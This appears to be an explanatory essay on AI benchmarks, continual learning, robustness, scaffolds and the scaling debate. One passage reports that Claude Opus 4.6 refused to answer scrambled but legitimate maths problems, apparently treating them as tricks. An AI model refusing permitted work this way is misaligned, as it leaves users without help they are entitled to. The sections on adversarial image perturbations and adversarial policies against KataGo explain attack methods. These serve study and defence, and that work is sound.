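In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%. The table gives percentage scores from later that year. Most come from the ARC Prize leaderboard, but the standard ARC-AGI-3 scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it has written between moves, while in the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

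| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The best models also learn these games in fewer actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September version of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this partly by inventing a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. Before the launch, the test's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games a model could finish.

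Models did not get there cheaply. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the organisers paid their human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition is also stricter than the score. The score counts the actions inside a game but ignores whatever the model practised beforehand, and a model trained on a million similar games would start with experience that the definition is meant to discount. (People do not come to the test fresh either, since most have played video games.)

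There is some evidence that models practise for the ARC-AGI benchmark in training. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark, its reasoning used ARC-AGI's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although its instructions didn't mention the code. The benchmark's designers concluded that developers' training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, whether intentionally or not.

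ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately unlike its public ones, but developers can still train on the general format. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of this kind, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had used. The comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra.

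A model does not need broad training to score well on the grid puzzles. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026. The winner of the previous year's competition had scored 24.03%, on a different set of puzzles. Some broad models do well on the grid puzzles but badly on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

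The results still rule out the strong claim that these systems can only repeat what they have practised. "AI does not have general intelligence," Chollet told The Indian Express shortly after the launch of ARC-AGI-3. "What it has is a lot of different skills." Those skills now include learning an unfamiliar game from scratch, at least when the game is small, its rules never change and there is a definite way to win. ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas.

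### Why a released model stops learning

Astra worked out each game while it played, with no change to its weights. A model can use what it learns this way only while the text containing it is in its context. A new bookkeeper needs to be told only once that a certain supplier bills in dollars, but a model needs the reminder in every new conversation unless software supplies it. Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, in One Useful Thing, calls this failure to remember new tasks a major source of jaggedness.

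Developers could keep training a model after release, but they usually freeze its weights, partly for practical reasons. Millions of people use the same weights, so anything the model learned from one customer would affect everybody and might reveal private information. An updated model would also need new safety tests.

The technical obstacle is that new training can interfere with old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it happens on a large scale. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning their two models on 40,000 worked maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. Their own Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, far more than with reinforcement learning. But its score fell from 29.4% to 18.8% on one coding test, from 66.2% to 22.0% on a test of following exact instructions, and from 42.2% to zero on a science test.

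The real loss is probably smaller than the score of zero implies. That test limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and the fine-tuned model had learned from long solutions, so it may have reached the limit before answering. Gemma, whose own style differed more from the Qwen solutions, got worse on nearly every test outside maths.

Reinforcement learning did less damage in this experiment. It strengthens the model's own successful solutions, so the model stays closer to its original behaviour, while fine-tuning pushes it towards one teacher's solution to each problem. Mixing old data into the new training also helps, as in the two-weight example, but the developer has to keep the old data and train on it again.

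A network can also lose much of its ability to learn new tasks. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. The network started each task with the weights from the previous one. It reached 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. This is different from forgetting, because each test was on the newest task.

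This happened partly because some neurons had stopped responding to any input. When a neuron's sum is negative, its output and the gradient for its weights are both zero, so a neuron whose sum is negative for every example never changes again. The researchers kept the network able to learn by continually giving new random weights to a few of the least useful neurons. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and developers of language models rarely train on thousands of separate tasks in sequence, so it is unclear how much this problem limits large models today.

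### Learning during use

The simplest remedy is to give the model more information in its input. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, and several current models accept a million or more, enough for a company's manuals and months of correspondence. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, learns entirely this way. But the model has to process the material again for each new task, or the developer has to pay to store the results, and even a million tokens will not hold years of experience.

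Written memory saves the important parts of a model's work, either in notes the model keeps or in a record that software stores for the model to search later. The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups show roughly how much it matters what a system keeps. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with only its own notes, and 98.6% for $17,332 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With the fuller record, the model did not have to work out the same things again. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for research papers with a related method, which gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.

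These results come from memory within a single game. Remembering a job for months is harder, because notes go out of date and an early mistake in them can mislead the model every time it reads them.

The most direct remedy is to change the weights during use. In test-time training, the program briefly trains the model on the new task's examples before the model answers. An ARC-AGI puzzle has only a few examples, so the program can make more by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. This method raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles to 53.5% in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the next year's winning entry built on the same method, added a large amount of artificial training data, and scored 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its model had only 4 billion parameters.

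The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, reached 91.25%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the team's press release, says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which includes test-time training.

Test-time training avoids catastrophic forgetting mainly because programs usually restore the model's original weights after each task. To build up skill over a long job, the model would have to keep its weight changes, and each new change could then interfere with what it learned earlier.

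## Do larger models fail less when the input or set-up changes?

Larger and newer models usually lose less accuracy than small ones when somebody rewords a question, adds irrelevant detail or takes a photograph in an unusual place. Much of this advantage exists because they are better at the task in general. Even a very strong system can have weaknesses that an opponent can find, and its score can depend heavily on the software around it.

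### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. To keep the arithmetic short, reduce each photograph to two numbers. One describes the animal's shape and is 0.5 for a cow and −0.5 for a camel. The other describes the background and is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. It is larger because a big patch of colour is easier to detect than an outline. The network's output is

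w₁ × shape + w₂ × background,

and training pushes this towards 1 for cows and −1 for camels.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ changes four times as fast as w₁. If both weights start at zero, they end at about 0.12 and 0.47. The network's output for a cow on grass is then 0.06 + 0.94 = 1, which is correct. For a cow on a beach, the output is 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88, so the network classifies it as a camel.

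Researchers call a cue like the background a shortcut, because it works on the training data but fails elsewhere. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, since test photographs usually come from the same collection and have the same backgrounds. Adding some photographs of cows on beaches to the training data would solve the problem, because the only weights that fit cows on both backgrounds are 2 for shape and 0 for background.

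### Many networks fit the same data

Without the beach photographs, any pair of weights with 0.5w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has a training loss of zero. Weights of 2 and 0 ignore the background, while weights of 0 and 0.5 ignore the animal. Both pairs fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on things like the random starting weights. If training starts at 1 and 0 instead of at zero, it ends at about 1.06 and 0.24. The cow on the beach then scores 0.06, barely enough for the network to classify it as a cow.

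Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on images with blur, pixelation and similar damage. Ordinary test scores therefore give an engineer little help in choosing the classifier that will do best on damaged images. The researchers found comparable problems in medical imaging and language processing.

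Making a network larger does not by itself prevent failures when the input or set-up changes, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same examples. More varied data can help by ruling out some of those ways.

### Tiny changes chosen to cause an error

A colour image at a common size for classifiers contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose somebody changes each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly see, and each number has a weight of about 0.01 in the output. Random changes mostly cancel, so the output moves by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or 0.04. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one. All the changes then add up, and the output moves by about 15. (μP deals with the same difference between √n and n.)

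Over such short distances, a deep network often behaves enough like a single weighted sum for the attack to work. Inputs made this way are called adversarial. They almost never occur by accident, so a network can have high average accuracy and still fail on nearly every image an attacker has altered.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that deep classifiers can perform very poorly on images that have been even slightly shifted or rotated. It also reports that resistance to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones, such as a change in the source of the photographs.

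### Better everywhere, or more robust?

If a larger model does better on unusual photographs, it may simply be a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test.

The expected accuracy comes from a trend fitted to many ordinary models. In the invented example below, each extra point on the standard test normally comes with 1.2 extra points on the shifted test.

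| Model | Standard test | Shifted test | Expected on shifted test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Large | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Small, with more varied data | 70% | 66% | 58% | +8 |
| Small, with a robustness method | 60% | 52% | 46% | +6 |

The large model makes fewer mistakes on the shifted test, which is what its users care about, but no fewer than its standard score predicts. The robustness method in the last row is a bad choice despite its positive effective robustness, because it lowered accuracy on the shifted test from 58% to 52%. The researchers call this change in shifted-test accuracy relative robustness, and they argue that a useful method has to improve both measures. In 2020, few models improved both, and none improved both by much.

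CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, changed this. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and users choose the categories by writing their names. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the same as a standard network that had trained on them. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. On household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%. Because the two scored the same on ImageNet, these gaps are effective robustness.

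Alex Fang and colleagues tested several explanations for CLIP's robustness in 2022, including the captions, the amount of data and the training objective, and attributed it mainly to the variety of the training images. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and a retrained CLIP still did well overall. But in a further study, when they removed drawings and other artistic styles, accuracy on those styles fell considerably. So part of CLIP's advantage on sketches came from having trained on sketches, which were a distribution shift for the ImageNet network but mostly not for CLIP.

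This also matters for language models, because their training data cover so much that it is hard to find a test that is really new to them.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a good place to look for weaknesses hidden by strong average performance. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers trained other programs solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

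The attackers were bad at Go in general and lost to amateurs. Their most effective strategy lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use this strategy, and it worked against several other superhuman programs.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training opponents were always trying to win. They presumably almost never played this way, because it is a poor strategy against anyone who sees the threat. More self-play of the same kind would have made KataGo stronger on average but might not have fixed this weakness.

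KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training, which made the program partly resistant, but the attackers could still find ways to beat it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

Playing an attacker that can practise against one fixed program without limit is a much harder test than ordinary use, so we can learn little from the results about how often KataGo would lose to a normal opponent. But they show that a program can be far better than any human at a game and still lose reliably to a strategy that an amateur would beat.

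### School maths with new names and numbers

The best-known test of brittleness in language models uses GSM8K, the set of school maths problems on which Marin's model had trouble. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. For a separate set, NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

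In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (2024 test) | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
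| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, but one of the two changes supports this conclusion better than the other.

Many models' scores dropped only slightly when the names and numbers changed, and the original scores are noisy because they come from only 100 questions. For a model that is right 85% of the time, chance alone typically moves the score by √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by 4.3 points, which is only slightly more than that.

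Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The change had a statistically significant effect on only eight of them. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. After adjusting for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight, so those models may have been struggling with the arithmetic rather than failing to understand the questions.

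The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy, and the re-analysis did not cover them. Some of these questions are arguably unfair, though the one about the small kiwis is not very ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might also wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. School problems seldom contain useless numbers, so subtracting them is a reasonable guess about what the teacher wants. The original study did not test people on the same questions, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes.

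### Retests on newer models

The small models have improved a great deal. One version of GSM-Symbolic makes the problems harder by adding two relevant clauses. In 2024, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 41.8% on it. In *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025), Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 87.9%. The two studies' set-ups were not identical, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

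Kirtane and colleagues also reworded 130 harder school problems in four ways each, keeping the numbers and the answers. Rewording made no real difference to GPT-5, whose accuracy went from 97.7% to 96.9%, or to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 96.1% to 96.4%. A specialised maths model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. Between these extremes, a model's size did not reliably predict how rewording affected it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained 1.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 4.4, though with so few problems, changes of this size may be partly chance.

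In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways, from mild to severe. The table gives accuracy for three of the four models tested. In every row except the first, accuracy is weighted toward questions whose text changed more.

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
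|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Different layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two stronger models, though GPT-4o-mini did badly on problems that contained them. This does not quite show that the stronger models would pass the NoOp test, because the clauses that test adds are meant to look relevant to the calculation.

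When a question had an impossible premise, say a class with minus four pupils, all three models pointed out the problem only 7–8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a number. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because with the same prompt the models declined to answer more than 90% of the time when essential information was missing.

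Tests of more recent models use harder problems. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition maths problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case, they told the models how to unscramble the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for a 7-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.

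Gemini still had an odd weakness, solving 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth in rows but 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. The results may understate the open models' ability, because the test counted any answer that reached the length limit as wrong and unscrambling takes a lot of text. These changes also test more than ordinary brittleness, since a person would need pen and paper to undo many of them.

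Stronger models also recover better from mistakes in their own working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this by inserting an error into models' partly finished solutions. Accuracy fell by 56% for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to carry on from the wrong number. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and their developers have released stronger models since. On the evidence so far, rewording and irrelevant detail now cause only minor problems for leading models on school maths, but still trip up many small models.

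### The wording of prompts

People who used language models a few years ago often had to try several versions of a prompt, much as engineers try several learning rates. Golsefid cites a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning affected accuracy. The largest change, 76 percentage points on one task, was in a model that was small even by the standards of the time.

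Długosz and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they changed the style of the worked examples in their prompts. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer. Eight models' scores had changed significantly on the new names and numbers, but for five of those models the change was not significant with any of four other prompt styles. A result about a model's reasoning can therefore depend on the style of the prompt.

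The layout changes in Golsefid's test made no difference to o4-mini but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 8 points. Users of current models seldom need to worry about colons and line breaks. They still have to say what they want. Conflicting instructions lowered the accuracy of every model in that test.

### The software around the model

Much of the remaining expert work has moved to the scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools. Its builders decide what the model keeps from earlier steps, when to shorten that record and how to check the results. A bad choice can ruin a good model's performance, as a bad learning rate can ruin a training run.

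The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described in the previous section. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it and found two causes in the official test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

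OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but with these changes GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

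A model that lacks memory can appear to reason poorly. A few months earlier, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to see where the two models' reasoning went wrong. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. OpenAI's result suggests that at least some of GPT-5.5's confusion came from the software.

GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, still showed this sensitivity. The previous section gave its two scores at the highest reasoning effort, and the gap between them was even wider at lower effort. Its score never fell below 96.7% when ARC Prize preserved its earlier reasoning, but fell as low as 17.5% when that reasoning was not preserved.

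Keeping all earlier work in the prompt can also make a model perform worse. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated maths problems in one prompt and marked only the last. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. In the models the researchers examined, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. The leading commercial models were less affected. A scaffold for such open models would have to remove old work, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed to keep it, so no single rule suits every model and task.

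A scaffold can also make up for brittleness. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that combines a model's maths reasoning with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On their own, two of the K2 models lost accuracy when researchers paraphrased the 30 problems of a 2026 competition. The 375-billion-parameter model fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 70%. With the system, both models solved all 30 problems in either wording.

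### A fault of the model or of the test?

OpenAI argues that the official software tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions it was not built for. The company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking, so the original comparison with humans was unfair to the model.

ARC Prize wanted every company's model to have the same simple interface, so that nobody could gain from software tailored to the test. The model could still write notes to itself, and the organisers believe that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with those. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its notes, so a better model can get quite far that way. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was therefore partly due to a real weakness in deciding what to write down.

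According to MINT Research, Chollet objected to scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, a distinction that seems right. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that he saw a possible fairness problem between companies but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

For someone deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.3% is the more useful number, because customers can turn on the same settings. But the model's ability to learn a game depended on somebody noticing that its memory was missing, and a customer whose scaffold has the same flaw may conclude that the model is not very good.

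Models are beginning to do some of this work themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

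## Is more scale enough, or is a different design needed?

The route-finding program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for its maze fits both sides of the argument over scaling. A large network learned to write the program, as people who believe in scaling would expect. But the program worked by explicit rules, which critics such as Marcus had long said neural networks lacked.

Scaling means improving models with more computation, more data and bigger networks while keeping the basic method. Few people deny that it has worked so far. People disagree about whether it can lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn whatever a person can learn.

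### The argument for scaling

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.
2. A model's loss falls predictably as its developers spend more computation on training.
3. Scaled models have already closed gaps that critics called fundamental.
4. So further scaling should close the gaps that remain.

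Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the historical case for scale. Many chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

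Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Knowledge added by hand improves a program on today's computers. But if the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, a method that can use the extra computation will have 32 times as much after a decade, while the hand-written knowledge will be no better.

The essay recommends search and learning in general, not language models in particular. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) that researchers still need "fancy algorithms", but ones that scale with computation.

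The premise about loss rests on curves such as

loss = E + A × C^(−α).

Here C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are fitted to data. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that α was about 0.05 for language models. If E is zero, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and a hundred times as much by 21%. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, point out that such laws let developers forecast the benefit of extra computation before paying for it.

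Many gaps in deep learning's abilities have closed, such as GPT-3's trouble with long sums and the first tested models' failure at ARC-AGI-3's games. But a list of closed gaps leaves out those still open, such as the inability to learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice.

### From lower loss to general ability

The conclusion also assumes that a lower loss brings general ability. This is the weakest step, because the loss is an average over data much like the training data. If one token in a million requires a certain skill, and a model without the skill has a loss of 5 on each of those tokens, then learning the skill perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.000005, too little to see on a graph.

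Small improvements can also matter more than they seem to. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. So a forecast of a larger model's loss doesn't settle which abilities it will gain, and the model could prove more or less capable than expected.

Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. Prediction error fell smoothly with scale, and models with lower error were better at planning. But in simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve tasks in which the robot had to handle an object and plan beyond the next obvious move.

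That result supports scaling for tasks close to the training data, but a low loss is much weaker evidence of how well a network will perform in unfamiliar situations. The cow-and-camel networks all had zero training loss but gave different answers for a cow on a beach.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the same gap with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that 100 times more scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. A 21% lower loss is compatible with both his view and the opposite one.

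### Symbols and exact rules

Marcus wrote in Nautilus in 2018 that deep learning was "the wrong tool for the job of cognition writ large". He thought it was good at perception, such as recognising syllables, but poor at abstract reasoning. His main example was a rule with variables, such as x = y + 2. A person who knows the rule can apply it to any number, even one they have never seen. Marcus calls giving y a value "binding". An ordinary program binds variables correctly every time, but a network may fail on values unlike its training examples, as Marcus's number-copying networks did.

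His remedy was still a hybrid. "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either," he wrote.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied at the time that nobody knew of any definite limits to deep learning, and Marcus accepted that nobody had proved one. A much better reply came later, when models learned to write and run code. A model that has to apply x = y + 2 to a million numbers can write one line of code, and the computer binds each number to y. People don't have to supply the rules either. By contrast, Transformer describes how researchers in the 1970s built a program for diagnosing infections by questioning doctors and writing out hundreds of if-then rules.

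Marcus can fairly call a model with a code interpreter a hybrid. But scaling helped make the network good enough to write the code, and the answer still depends on which program the network produces. If the network misinterprets the question, the answer will be wrong even though the interpreter runs the program correctly.

Systems designed as hybrids from the start, often called neurosymbolic, have had real successes. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check every step. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The general-purpose models that solved five problems the next year worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Formal checking can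 still help general-purpose models, as it did for the K2 models.

### World models and JEPA

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said before leaving Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table or "learn to drive in 20 hours of practice". He objects to what today's networks learn to predict, and wants systems to have a world model, which predicts the results of actions so that the system can plan.

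His proposed design is JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. A language model can give two equally likely next words a probability of 50% each. This doesn't work for video, because nobody can list every possible frame. A network that has to predict a single next frame does best by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blur.

Suppose a video shows a ball that moves one unit per frame and a leaf that flickers at random between −1 and 1. If a network predicts the frames directly, its best guess for the leaf is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 in every frame, however long it trains. A JEPA uses an encoder, a network that turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers, and predicts the next frame's list. The encoder can keep the ball's position and drop the leaf, so the prediction error can fall to zero.

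Unfortunately, the error is also zero if the encoder turns every frame into the number 7. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it by adding a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty.

The penalty is large unless the encodings are spread out in a bell curve. An encoder that always outputs 7 gets the full penalty, and one that keeps only the leaf can't predict anything. The ball's position varies between videos and is predictable, so keeping it gives a low total.

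The design has its own risk, because something hard to predict can still matter. A driver, for example, can't be sure what a pedestrian will do next but still needs to watch them.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta used this approach to control robots. They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, then froze it. They trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the encoding changes after each movement. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, simulates many possible movements, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot arm makes that movement, and the system plans again.

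They tested it in two labs that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. Octo, the comparison model, learned by copying demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

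V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The researchers fine-tuned Octo with standard settings, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. They also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and did worse at handling objects.

For the pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2 still needed people to give it two pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal. It was also brittle, because its predictions depended on the camera's position. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked for everything.

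Planning many steps ahead is difficult because each prediction builds on the last and the errors add up. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several world models, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail and setting subgoals for the ones below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. The three-level version did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the task's recordings were too short to train the top level. The researchers also used recordings from real robots to test the quality of the plans, but did not run those plans on a robot. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does include tests on real robots, and reports gains of up to 44 percentage points from adding a high-level planner to existing world models.

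LeCun's company, AMI Labs, works on such models in Paris. It launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Sacra's *AMI Labs* reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was still doing fundamental research. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) calls RoboJEPA's scaling law the company's most exposed public bet, though Zholus and colleagues did that work at Meta.

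The best reply to LeCun is that scaled models can learn about the physical world too. Gemini Robotics 2.5's work for Mercedes-Benz is far more practical than moving a cup in a lab, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. RoboJEPA's results also weaken the contrast between the two approaches, because they suggest that LeCun's design needs scale too. Only RoboJEPA models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it.

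### Learning from experience

Sutton doubts that language models follow his own lesson. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say in a situation but not what happens when they act. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong," he said. He wants agents that learn from the results of their own actions throughout their lives, as animals do. (A squirrel, he pointed out, doesn't go to school.)

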